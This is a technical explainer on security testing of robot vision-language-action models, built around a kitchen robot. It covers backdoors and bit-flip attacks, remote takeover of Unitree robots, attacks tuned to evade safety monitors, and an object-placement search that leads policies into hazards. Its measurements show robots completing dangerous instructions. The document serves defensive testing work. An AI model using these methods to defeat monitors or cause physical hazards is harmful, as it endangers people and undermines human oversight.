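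The repeated corrections in a flow-matching model may pull a disturbed result back towards normal motion. Makers should not treat this as a defence, though, because a better search method reduced the number of flips needed for π0 from about 1,000 to about 100, and another improvement might reduce it again.

The damaging bits were concentrated in a few layers close to the action output, so fewer weights need protection. In one policy that calculates movements directly, protecting 5.3% of the weights raised the number of flips needed to break it from 3 to 100. Yudong Gao and colleagues also reproduced the effect of 100 chosen flips on a physical robot by altering the weights in software. The robot completed none of 20 tasks, compared with 14 of 20 with intact weights and 16 of 20 after random flips. Because they did not cause the flips in the robot's memory from outside, the trials show how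 much damage the flips do but not how easily an attacker could cause them.

*FlipVLA* (2026) presents an attack that installs a backdoor in a VLA model using only bit flips. When the flips happen in memory, the model file on disk is unchanged, so checking that file does not reveal the attack.

### Taking over the robot's software

An attacker can take control of a robot through conventional hacking, without any knowledge of machine learning. In 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed two problems in robots from Unitree, which makes the robot dog that Robey and colleagues jailbroke. An older dog, the Go1, came with an undocumented remote-access service that let anyone with the right key reach the robot over the internet. In several newer models, including the Go2 dog and the G1 humanoid, a flaw in the wireless set-up function let a person nearby take full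 control. A compromised robot could then infect others within Bluetooth range. Neither disclosure describes attacks on customers.

Neither problem involved a VLA model, but both matter for a robot that has one. An intruder with full control of the robot's main computer can replace the model's weights, alter the camera images or send movement commands straight to the motion controller. The model's refusals and any software filter on the same computer then no longer protect people. The safety-rated controller still works if the intruder cannot change its settings.

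One tampered update could spread the damage to every kitchen robot the maker has sold. Feng and colleagues place update channels in the same layer of a robot system as cloud training and the data that connects a fleet to shared models. They also observe that the industry focuses on accuracy and cost and often adds security late, which fits the Unitree cases.

### What a tester can check

**Origin of weights and data.** The maker should record where each set of weights and recordings came from, and store a cryptographic fingerprint of every file. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has altered the file since its publication, but it doesn't help if the publisher planted the backdoor. Spot checks can also miss altered recordings. If ten tasks each have one altered recording, reviewing a random tenth of the data misses all ten about 35% of the time, and a reviewer who does see one may not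 recognise a smooth drift in it.

**Retesting after every change.** Fine-tuning can leave an old backdoor in place, and the new recordings used for it can introduce another. So the tester should repeat the security tests after each fine-tuning and each conversion of the weights to a smaller format. In their survey of physical AI, Gao and colleagues point out that new weights need validation before release and that releasing them does not by itself activate them on a robot. The tester should therefore confirm which version the robot is running.

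A tester can search for backdoor triggers by placing household objects in the scene one at a time, adding unusual words to the instruction, and comparing the results with the same task without them. If a blue mug disturbs the arm, the tester can put a white mug in the same place to check whether the colour matters or any extra object would disturb it. A tester with the model's weights can also compare the image encoder's output with that of a trusted copy, and look for objects that change one far more than the other. This would probably expose a backdoor like BadVLA, but an attacker who expected the check could try to keep the difference small.

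Some defences look for signs of an attack while the robot works. *TrustVLA* (2026) locates a small suspicious region in the camera image, fills it in and passes the repaired image to the policy. In its example runs, the arm returned to its normal task. A tester could similarly cover one object in recordings of failed trials and check whether the policy then produces the correct movement.

The tester should offer the robot an update without a valid signature, an update with altered contents and an old version with known flaws, and confirm that it rejects all three. Wireless set-up should stop accepting new connections once the owner has finished it, and the documentation should list every remote-access service. To test for bit flips, the tester can alter weights in a test robot's memory and check whether the software detects the change before the arm moves.

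### What black-box testing cannot rule out

A tester who can only give inputs and watch outputs cannot show that a model has no backdoor. Trying 1,000 objects five times each takes 5,000 trials, which is feasible in simulation. If the trigger is a combination of an object and a word, as in BackdoorVLA, 1,000 objects and 1,000 words make a million pairs, which take five million trials. The trigger could also be an arrangement of ordinary objects, and a tester cannot list every possible arrangement.

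A clean result therefore covers only the triggers the tester tried, on the weights the robot was running that day. The test record should list both. Access to the weights makes the search more efficient but does not make it complete, and no test before delivery can detect a later bit flip or update.

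## Testing the safety limits that sit outside the policy

Testing the kitchen robot's safety limits can replace testing its policy for injuries that depend only on speed, force or distance, provided that the limits work. The safety-rated controller can cap the arm's speed and force and keep it away from people whatever the policy outputs, so a printed pattern or a hidden backdoor can only cause movements that the controller allows. The limits are also easier to test, because an engineer can measure a speed limit but cannot try every possible trigger.

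### Stopping, keeping a distance and limiting force

A protective stop halts the robot automatically when a sensor detects a person in the wrong place, while an emergency stop needs someone to press a button. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that a protective stop on an ordinary machine removes power, so the machine coasts or brakes to a standstill. Engineers call the immediate removal of power Stop Category 0.

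Speed and separation monitoring lets a person and a robot move in the same space as long as the robot could stop before they meet. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, give the specification's formula for the minimum distance:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 0.5. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

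| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's movement until the robot stands still | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| S_r | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 |
| S_s | The robot's stopping distance | Measured | 0.08 |
| C | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | Allowance | 0.10 |
| Z_d + Z_r | Uncertainty about the positions of person and robot | Allowance | 0.07 |
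| S | Minimum distance | Sum | 0.94 |

The person's movement makes up about two thirds of the distance, so a slow reaction by the robot lengthens it considerably. If the reaction time rises to 0.3 seconds, the minimum distance grows to 1.36 metres. The person's speed of 1.6 metres per second is an assumption for systems that do not measure how fast people move, and it rises to 2.0 metres per second when the person is within half a metre. A child running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds before the arm in this example stops.

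According to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, engineers generally calculate the safe distance for each moving part, including the tool and the load. If the kitchen robot's controller measures from the gripper, a 20-centimetre knife pointing at the person takes up 20 of the 94 centimetres.

Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can press or strike. ISO/TS 15066 sets limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body, and Bricher and Müller convert them into a maximum robot speed for each part. They note that factories usually assess the expected forces before installation, for known positions and speeds. Assessing contact in advance is harder for a robot that picks up whatever someone asks for, because the pressure depends on the object. A force of 50 newtons produces a pressure of 50 newtons per square centimetre when spread over one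 square centimetre of rubber, but 5,000 newtons per square centimetre at a knife point of one square millimetre.

The kitchen robot cannot stay 94 centimetres from someone while handing them a cup of tea. It would have to switch to force limiting for the handover, when a hot drink or a blade is closest to the person and a force limit is least relevant to the danger.

### Dangerous tasks that need only ordinary movements

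Some tasks are dangerous however gently the arm moves. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether VLA models avoid such tasks. It pairs each dangerous task with harmless versions that have the same layout and starting positions and need nearly the same movement. For example, the robot places a power bank on a tray in the harmless version and on a cooktop in the dangerous one. Performance on the harmless version shows whether the robot has the skill for the dangerous one, so the researchers do not mistake a lack of skill for caution.

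The benchmark contains 51 scenarios covering seven kinds of hazard, including fire, chemicals, electricity and contaminated food. For the main experiments, Chen and colleagues chose ten pairs of harmless and dangerous tasks and fine-tuned four VLA models on 1,000 demonstrations of the harmless tasks only. As the models became better at the harmless tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. After training, π0 completed 36% of the harmless tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones in simulation.

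A robot may carry out most of a dangerous action and then drop the object, so the researchers also recorded when the hand or the object reached a position from which harm was imminent. π0 reached such a position in 61% of dangerous runs. On the socket task, the model NORA completed slightly fewer dangerous runs than VLA-Adapter (34% compared with 36%) but came close to harm much more often (62% of runs compared with 46%).

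They then ran π0 on a physical Franka arm for 100 trials per instruction, using a soft mannequin for the baby and safe substitutes for the other hazards. The last column shows the results after the further training described below.

| Task | Harmless version completed | Dangerous version completed | Dangerous version after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 0% |
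| Inserting an object into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 1% |
| Discarding valuables | 42% | 41% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 0.4% |

The arm followed a dangerous instruction although nobody had tampered with the model or its camera, as expected of a model whose training recordings never show a robot declining a task. These trials are also the best answer to the maker's objection, because the paired tasks need comparable movements. A limit on speed or force that allows the harmless task will usually allow the dangerous one too.

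Refusal training adds recordings in which the arm approaches the scene and then returns to its starting position. It nearly eliminated the dangerous completions, and the arm still completed 47.4% of the harmless tasks. But the new recordings came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests, and in simulation the remaining failures were mostly in pairs that looked alike. The instructions were also plain, so the results do not show whether the arm would still refuse when faced with a printed patch or a few altered characters.

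### Adding a supervisor that can recognise danger

A separate vision-language model could monitor the scene and freeze the arm when a task looks dangerous. Chen and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-VL-32B, which checked the instruction and the camera image at the start of each task and about every 20 steps after that. The model detected every electrical, fire and privacy hazard and 93% of the dangers to people, but only 73% of the chemical hazards and none of the threats to property. It also raised false alarms in 33% of the harmless fire scenarios and 22% of the harmless ones involving people.

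Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested how well general models could do this job. Their benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, has three parts:

- **Text.** The 319 written scenarios draw on injury reports from American hospitals. In one of them, a three-year-old has put a grandmother's pill in his mouth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of cases on average. The top models scored 74% when they had to judge whether a proposed action would make things better or worse.
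- **Video.** The researchers generated 287 short videos in which a safe situation turns dangerous. Accuracy at recognising the risk was 27% lower than for text with Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower with GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury with an average error of 0.75 seconds.
- **Images.** In 164 cases, a model received a picture and a rule about the robot's body, such as a ban on lifting anything over 20 kilograms, and had to point to objects the robot could handle. The models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

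These models date from September 2025, and newer ones may score higher. The gap between text and video is the more useful finding, because a robot's supervisor has to work from live video. An error of 0.75 seconds is also large for the separation calculation, because a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in that time.

This kind of supervisor is also slow. Li and colleagues estimate that it checks about once per second, in which time an arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels 25 centimetres. A smaller model on the robot could check more often, but Jindal and colleagues found that smaller models were generally worse at recognising danger.

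### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

The kitchen robot stands on wheels, so it stays upright without power. A walking robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so if a protective stop cuts the power, it may fall on the person who triggered the stop. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap, because safety engineers conventionally assume that a machine without power is harmless.

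Researchers built a 3 by 1.5 metre workspace for a Unitree G1 humanoid to find out where conventional methods stop working. A light curtain guarded the open side, and a safety-rated controller sent stop commands over a wireless link. Conventional methods could rate the equipment up to where the command left the controller. Software on the robot's ordinary Linux computer then received the command and instructed the balancing policy to stand still. Nobody could assign a reliability rating to this last part, and the researchers do not claim one for the whole chain.

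This arrangement also creates a security problem, because the stop depends on a computer that an intruder might control. An intruder who exploited the G1's wireless flaw, described earlier, could probably make the robot ignore a stop command even if the light curtain and the external controller worked correctly.

Whether a humanoid can stop safely also depends on what it is doing at the time. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a set of states from which a fallback controller can reliably bring the robot to a stable position. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) notes that during a fast run or a sharp turn, forcing the robot to stop upright can be worse than a controlled fall. Its method learns to predict which response is better. In simulation, a G1 humanoid stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states.

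That is a good result for stops at random moments, but the stop still failed in about 6,500 states. An attacker who controls the policy could steer the robot towards one of these states and then trigger the light curtain. The tester should therefore measure the stop's average success rate and also search for the worst moment to stop a balancing robot. Standards committees are still working on requirements for balancing robots.

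### Monitors that use the same camera

Some monitors check for signs that the policy has gone wrong. If a monitor uses the same camera as the policy, one altered image can mislead both. Suppose the kitchen robot has software that stops the arm when a hand comes near the knife. If an intruder replaces the live video with a recording of an empty worktop, neither the policy nor the monitor can detect the hand.

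A monitor can also depend too heavily on the model it supervises. Some newer models predict future images along with their actions, and *BadWAM* (2026) points out that a monitor may approve an action because the predicted future looks plausible. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested a monitor that compares a model's stated plan with its movements. The monitor caught almost every simple swap of one object for another, but did no better than chance against an attacker who had adapted to it.

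Information from a different sensor gives better protection. Wang and colleagues had suggested using the arm's physical structure to reject false visual evidence. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tests a defence of this kind, which compares the camera image with the robot's joint readings. Attackers who knew exactly how the detector worked could evade it only by weakening their attack until it had about the same effect as random noise. This is encouraging evidence that the defence works against patches that disguise the arm's position. It does not cover an intruder who can also falsify the joint readings, or an attack that changes which object the robot picks up without altering how the arm looks.

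### Filters that correct an unsafe action

Many of the filters that replace an unsafe command with the nearest safe one use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the robot is in a safe state and zero at the boundary. In a collision filter, h can be the gap between the hand and an obstacle. The filter chooses the action u closest to the VLA model's action, u_VLA, by minimising

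‖u − u_VLA‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

The condition limits how fast the gap may shrink. With α(h) = 10h, the hand may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second when the gap is 5 centimetres, and at up to 0.1 metres per second when it is 1 centimetre. When the gap is zero, the hand may not come any closer, but it can still move sideways or away.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds such a filter, called AEGIS, to the VLA model π0.5. A vision-language model first identifies the obstacle most likely to be in the way. An object detector then finds it in the image, and depth measurements give its position. The software encloses the obstacle and the robot's hand in two ellipsoids, and the filter keeps the ellipsoids apart. The filter calculation takes about 0.36 milliseconds per step, which is negligible compared with the time the VLA model takes.

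In 1,600 simulated runs with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path, the share without a collision rose from 18.7% to 77.9% when the policy controlled only the hand's position, and from 17.1% to 68.9% when it also controlled rotation. Task success also improved, from 57.8% to 67.5% with rotation included, partly because the robot knocked over fewer objects that then blocked its way.

Hu and colleagues prove that the robot's hand will never touch the obstacle if the software has identified the right obstacle and enclosed all of it in the ellipsoid. About 31% of the runs with rotation still had a collision. They attribute most of the remaining collisions to failures of these assumptions, such as naming the wrong object or discarding too many depth points. The filter protects only the hand, so the elbow can still hit something. They leave fast-moving obstacles, which can include a person's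 hand, to future work.

An attacker could target any assumption about perception. For example, a visitor could put a conspicuous box on the worktop so that the software identifies it as the obstacle and ignores a person's arm. The mathematical guarantee would still hold for the box, but it would not protect the arm. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) points out that classical barrier filters implicitly assume full perception of the environment. One response is to include perceptual uncertainty in the limits, as *GUARDIAN* (2026) does to withstand attacks on perception. The robot must then normally keep a larger distance from obstacles, which makes it less useful in a small kitchen.

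*Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (Ghosh, Sow and Zhang, 2026) shows that a filter's performance can depend heavily on its surroundings. The study counted the simulation steps in which a G1 was in collision. With 5, 15 and 30 obstacles, a barrier-function filter had 0, 35 and 106 such steps, while another filter, SMA, had 0, 168 and 96, so which filter did better depended on the number of obstacles. Noisy distance readings and delayed sensing also changed the results. Some runs repeatedly produced the message "No Solution", which suggests that the filter could not always satisfy every constraint. The study is small, covers one task and has not been peer reviewed, but its results are a reason to test filters in crowded workspaces.

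*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) instead builds the safety constraint into the process that generates the movement. Other filters, cited in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), enforce rules about the meaning of a scene as well as its geometry. A rule against holding a cup of tea over a laptop could prevent damage that a collision filter would allow, but only if the software recognises the cup, the tea and the laptop correctly.

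### Three checks on the limits

The tester disconnects the policy and sends dangerous commands straight to the motion controller, with a dummy in place of a person. These should include the largest possible step towards the dummy, a sudden reversal with the heaviest load, and values outside the range of the training data. The tester measures the reaction time, stopping distance and contact force, and puts the results into the separation formula. Some trials should begin just after a sensor has taken a reading, because Bricher and Müller saw the longest delays when an event happened just after one camera image and was not captured until the next.

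If the speed and force limits hold throughout, the tester has little reason to use the attack budget on making the policy move too fast or press too hard. The same check also shows which outcomes the limits do not prevent. The tester can command the gripper to open above the dummy's lap, or tip a bottle over a cup, and see whether anything stops it. The attacks on the policy should concentrate on the actions that nothing stopped.

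**Attack the policy and the monitor together.** As with the image defences, the tester should assume an attacker who knows about the monitor, and search for inputs that minimise

L = L_attack + λ · L_detection,

where the first term is lower when the robot moves closer to a hazardous outcome, and the second is lower when the monitor is less suspicious. A small λ tends to produce a strong attack that the monitor notices, and a large one a weak attack that it misses. The tester tries a range of values and counts the hazardous outcomes that occur before the monitor steps in. For a filter, the search should also target whatever locates the obstacles.

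An attacker can exploit a cautious safeguard to make the robot stop needlessly. A visitor might leave objects at the edge of the laser scanner's range, or add a picture of flames to a harmless scene. Altered images can also freeze the policy itself, and *ActFovea* (2026) cites one such attack, FreezeVLA. The tester should trigger stops while the kitchen robot is carrying tea or blocking a doorway, and record what happens to the load and whether the robot can resume safely.

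*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends reporting safety gains alongside normal task success, delay, intervention frequency and recovery rate. Otherwise, a monitor that halts every task would get a perfect safety score. In a home, frequent false stops can also become a hazard, because the family may tape over the scanner to keep the robot moving.

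## Running the trials and reading the results

A test of the kitchen robot needs thousands of attempted attacks. If each trial takes ten minutes, including putting everything back in place, a laboratory can run only about 50 a day on one robot. Testers therefore search for attacks in simulation and check the most dangerous ones on the real robot. The value of the result then depends on how well the simulator predicts real behaviour and how much testers can conclude from a limited number of real trials.

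### From baseline to retest

The tester first freezes one version of the robot and records the model's weights, the software and the settings of the safety-rated controller. The robot then runs its normal tasks without an attack. These baseline runs provide a comparison for the attacked trials and show which tasks the robot can do at all. When Yang and colleagues optimised their patterned ball, they skipped tasks that the policy had already failed without it. That saves computing time, but a test report should still list those tasks, because a robot that mishandles a knife when no one is attacking it is also dangerous.

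The search in simulation comes next. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, show how to search for hazards directly. They leave the instruction and the model alone and add one risky object to a simulated scene. First they run the task normally and record where the robot's hand travels, grips and moves back and forth. They place the object in one of those areas, run the policy, and shift the object towards the point x* where the hand came closest to it:

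p_new = p + α · (x* − p) / ‖x* − p‖.

Here p is the object's position and α is the length of the shift. If the hand passed 6 centimetres to the left of a glass and α is 2 centimetres, the next run starts with the glass 2 centimetres further left. The search ends when the chosen unsafe event happens.

Within ten rounds, this method produced the unsafe event in 65% of runs with OpenVLA and 95.5% with π0.5, the lowest and highest rates among six models. Yuhao Zhang and colleagues found that in most unsafe runs the robot was still working on its task when the event happened, and in some it finished the task, so the hazards did not come from a policy that had broken down. A visitor with no knowledge of machine learning could copy this attack using an ordinary glass.

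The tester then selects the worst attacks, some of which will look worse than they are because of luck. Suppose 100 patterns each cause a hazardous outcome in 10% of runs, and the tester tries each one ten times. The most successful pattern will probably cause a hazardous outcome in at least four of its ten runs. The tester should therefore run the leading candidates again with new random starting points and measure their strength only from the new runs. The selection should also cover all five hazardous outcomes.

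The tester repeats the attack on the real robot with the policy running live. Playing back the recorded movements is less informative, because contact depends on tiny differences in position. *R2S-Eval* (2026) reports that small errors in objects' starting positions can change when contact happens, so that a movement that worked on a real robot fails in simulation.

Repair can mean changing the policy, adding a monitor or removing the hazard. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) collected about 100 extra demonstrations in each of the three conditions they expected to be worst for a robot arm. After further training, the arm's success rate in those conditions was two to seven times what it had been. Yuhao Zhang and colleagues trained a monitor on data from their own attacks, and the monitor reduced the success of those attacks by up to 59.5%. Physical changes,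 such as carrying knives in a closed tray, are often better because they work whatever the policy does.

A repaired robot is a new version, so the tester repeats the baseline and then searches for attacks from the beginning. Rerunning the old attacks is a useful quick check that the repair does what its designers intended, but it doesn't replace the new search.

### What each test bed gets wrong

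A physics simulator calculates movement and contact from equations. A learned video simulator uses a video model to predict what the robot's cameras would show after each movement. Both have weaknesses that matter for the kitchen robot.

| | Physics simulator | Learned video simulator | Guarded hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Up to months to match a real scene, then thousands of cheap runs | A photograph and an edit per scene, but heavy computation and often human scoring | About ten minutes of staff time per trial, plus breakages |
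| Realism | Distances and forces are easy to read off, but pictures can look artificial | Realistic pictures, including people and soft objects, but no measured forces | Real light, contact, delays and stopping distances |
| Known errors | Wrong friction, contact timing and lighting | Objects that appear from nowhere, poor contact with small objects, short runs | Few trials, uneven resets, a dummy in place of a person |
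| Use for the kitchen robot | Knife distance, speed, and large searches | Unusual scenes that are hard to build | Final rates, contact force, and the safety-rated controller |

### How well simulated failures predict real ones

Majumdar and colleagues tried to predict failures without simulating any movement. An image editor changes one feature of an ordinary camera picture, for example by adding a person near the table. Software then compares the policy's internal description of the edited picture with its descriptions of familiar ones, and flags the picture if the difference is too large. The predicted success rate is

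1 − (flagged pictures / all edited pictures).

The researchers chose the threshold so that this formula predicts the correct success rate in normal conditions. If the software flags 90 of 100 pictures with a different table height, the predicted success rate at that height is 10%.

Researchers compared the method's predictions with more than 500 real trials under 12 changed conditions. Altering the table height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing near the table made little difference, and the method ranked these two changes correctly. Its average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another. Neither policy was a VLA model. The method uses only the first camera image of a task, so it cannot detect a change that the image doesn't show, such as a heavier pan. Because it predicts failed tasks rather than hazards,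 a tester can use it to decide where to look for hazards but not to count them.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) let VLA models act inside generated video. The team trained the video model Veo 2 on robot recordings to generate what four cameras would see, given a starting image and a series of robot poses. The team then tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks in the simulator and compared the results with over 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. It also ranked the effects of scene changes well, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates for one policy.

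The team then used an image editor to add hazards to the scenes. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a human hand near the block. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still inside. Both behaviours appeared again when the team rebuilt the scenes with real props. These results are the most relevant to the kitchen robot, but they are only examples. The team doesn't report how often predicted hazards turned out to be real, or estimate how many real hazards the simulator missed. Each run lasted only eight seconds, which is too short to unload a dishwasher or to find out whether a towel left on the hob catches fire.

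Physics simulators vary in how well they predict real results. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three of them with real trials of five VLA models, using 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The simulators' average rank correlations with the real trials were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70, where 1 means that simulator and reality put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. One simulator ranked the models perfectly when the wording of instructions changed, but had a correlation of zero when the lighting or image sharpness changed. A tester could therefore trust it for one attack family and be misled by it for another. The real rankings were also uncertain, because each model had only five real trials per task and type of change.

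Training the models briefly on data from the best simulator raised that simulator's correlation from 0.70 to 0.88. This is reasonable for comparing models but awkward in a security test, because it changes the weights and the tester would be attacking a slightly different model from the one in the product.

Other studies support using simulators more to compare policies than to estimate absolute success rates. In *DREAM* (2026), success rates in a reconstructed scene were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower than on the real robot, but the policies ranked in the same order. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations between a learned simulator's results and real-world results across four tasks, with 20 starting arrangements per task. The benchmark *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its rankings against real-world results on only one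 task, because its scenes are hard to recreate physically.

A simulator that underestimates how often a robot completes its tasks can also underestimate the hazards, because a robot that keeps dropping the knife in simulation will never carry it to the dummy.

There is less evidence about attacks designed to mislead a policy. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) wrapped optimised patterns around a cube and a cylinder to draw a robot's hand towards them. The attacks succeeded in 72% to 76% of simulated runs. On a real robot, with 30 trials per combination, they succeeded in 60% and 73% of trials in one setting and 50% and 53% in another. The drop from simulation could be chance in the first setting but is too large for that in the second. The policy was a small one trained for reaching, so the drop may differ for VLA models. Yang and colleagues report that about 81% to 82% of their ball's effect on VLA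 models transferred from simulation to the real robot.

One reason for such losses is that path smoothing and mechanical redundancy can partly compensate for a wrong decision, as *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) points out. The paper's patch still made every real task fail, but with only three repeats. Three failures out of three are compatible with a true failure rate as low as 37%.

Tests on real robots can also confirm failures caused by an object's shape. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) deforms ordinary objects in simulation until a policy can no longer handle them, and tests some of the resulting shapes on real robots. In every such study, researchers choose which simulated failures to rebuild, so they learn about the simulation's false alarms but little about the dangers it missed. The tester of the kitchen robot should therefore also test the real robot against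 a random sample of attacks that did badly in simulation.

### What a clean result proves

If the robot produces no hazardous outcome in n trials, the true rate may still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate p at which n clean trials would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

The bound is about 9.5% for 30 clean trials and about 1% for 300. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most robotics studies report 20 to 40 trials. Even if all of those trials were clean, the bound would be between 7% and 14%.

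Small samples also make comparisons uncertain. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) planted a backdoor in a VLA model, and the triggered robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 real trials. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is 47% to 68%. Results by task ranged from 8 of 20 trials to 14 of 20. The intervals for those two tasks are 22% to 61% and 48% to 85%, so the trials do not establish that one task is more vulnerable than the other. With the trigger, the robot failed its original task in 72 of 80 trials, but it also failed in 32 of 80 without the trigger.

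These calculations assume independent trials, but repeated trials of one attack are not independent samples of what an attacker might do. Suppose a tester tries ten attack patterns 30 times each, and none of the 300 trials succeeds. If a pattern tends to work either nearly every time or not at all, the tester effectively has only ten samples, and the upper bound on the share of dangerous patterns is 26% rather than 1%.

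The bound also applies only to the conditions that the tester sampled. A different kitchen, a lower sun or new model weights can change the rate. Most importantly, the bound describes a fixed attack, but a real attacker who sees an attack fail will change it. However many trials the robot passes with last year's pattern, they cannot show what an attacker would find with another week of computing.

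Simulated runs can tighten the estimate if the tester pairs some of them with real ones. Badithela and colleagues calculate

estimate = average simulated result + average of (real − simulated result) over the pairs.

Suppose the kitchen robot completes 70% of 2,000 simulated tasks. In 60 tasks that the tester runs both ways, it completes 75% in reality and 65% in simulation. The tester adds this 10-point difference to the 70%, which gives an estimated real success rate of 80%. The method produces a valid confidence interval, and it needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials when simulated and real scores were moderately correlated. In one case the correlation was close to zero, and the simulated runs didn't help.

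This works for average performance in randomly chosen conditions. It is harder to apply to attacks that the tester selected for being the worst, because they are not a random sample. Rare hazards are also difficult, because 60 pairs would probably contain no real case of an outcome that happens once in 200 trials.

### Why trials cannot demonstrate a performance level

A safety function would have to run for about 3 million hours without a failure for trials alone to show, with 95% confidence, that it meets the PL d limit of one dangerous failure per million hours. One robot running day and night would need 342 years, and 1,000 robots would need about four months. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

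Engineers avoid this by calculating the performance level from the failure rates of components, how the circuits back each other up, and the share of faults that self-checks detect. Nobody has equivalent failure rates for the parts of a neural network. If the kitchen robot completes 300 clean five-minute trials, it has run for 25 hours. The upper bound is then 0.12 hazardous outcomes per hour, which is 120,000 times the limit for PL d.

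The hourly rate of successful attacks depends on how often somebody attacks, so more trials would not make the two numbers comparable. Adversarial trials can expose a weakness in the policy and show that a protection works against a stated attacker, but any claim to PL d has to be based on the safety-rated controller.

### Why the attack budget belongs on the graph

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

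1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If p is 1%, the upper bound from 300 clean trials, a teenager who tries 200 instructions has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that this chance is below 5%, the tester would need about 11,700 clean trials. *RedVLA* accounts for repeated attempts with a measure that counts an attack as successful if at least one of K trials ends in the unsafe event.

Real attempts are not independent, because the attacker learns from each one. The formula can therefore understate the danger, and the tester should measure how success grows with effort. This can be done by plotting the share of attackers who have achieved a hazardous outcome against the attack budget, such as instructions tried or hours of computing. Two robots might both be at 5% after ten instructions, but at 8% and 70% after 200. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, a slightly larger budget would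 likely give a worse result.

### A worked campaign for the kitchen robot

The tester counts each search, rather than each trial, as one result, because trials of the same attack resemble each other. Each search imitates one attacker, starting in a new kitchen layout and staying within that attacker's budget. It produces one attack, which the tester then runs ten times on the real robot. Thirty searches per family therefore give 30 separate results.

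| Family and attacker | One search in simulation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions: teenager | 200 instructions, each chosen after seeing the last result | Harmless rewordings of the same tasks |
| Printed patterns and objects: visitor | A week of computing on the public weights, ending with the best of ten designs | A random-noise sheet or a plain ball of the same size |
| Altered pictures and text: intruder | One day with a copy of the policy | Random noise of the same strength |
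| Hidden triggers: supplier | 400 objects and unusual words, different in each search | The same object in another colour, or a common word |

The four families take 1,200 real trials. Another 300 trials without an attack and 300 with controls bring the total to 1,800, or about 300 hours of work. Yang and colleagues took about a week to optimise their patterned ball on one powerful graphics processor, so the visitor's 30 searches would be practical if the maker ran them in parallel.

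Fu and colleagues give another reason to include controls. When they tried earlier optimised patches, made from real recordings, on 12 simulated models, an average of 18% to 21% of runs failed. A plain picture of a robot arm caused 23% to fail.

The tester can draw on the same hospital injury reports as Jindal and colleagues to design the layouts. The reports come from an American system that collects about 500,000 a year from around 100 hospitals, each with a short description of the case. Using reported kitchen injuries would make the scenes depend less on the tester's imagination, although the reports describe accidents that didn't involve robots.

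Nobody should be within reach of the robot while it can move. The trials take place in a fenced area where opening the gate cuts the power, and an operator outside has an emergency stop. A dummy replaces the person, a blunt replica replaces the knife, and lukewarm dyed water replaces the tea. The replica should have the weight and shine of the real knife, or the policy may treat it differently. The first trials of each attack run at reduced speed, but the trials counted in the results run at the product's normal speed. The robot and the attack software stay on an isolated network so that a tampered model or a working attack cannot reach a customer's robot.

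The stopping rules are set before the first trial. The operator ends a trial when the robot is about to damage the fence, or when something unplanned happens. The tester may end a whole family early if it has clearly failed, but may not stop early because the results look good, or add trials until they do. For this campaign, the maker decides in advance to release the robot only if none of the 30 searches in any family leads to a hazardous outcome.

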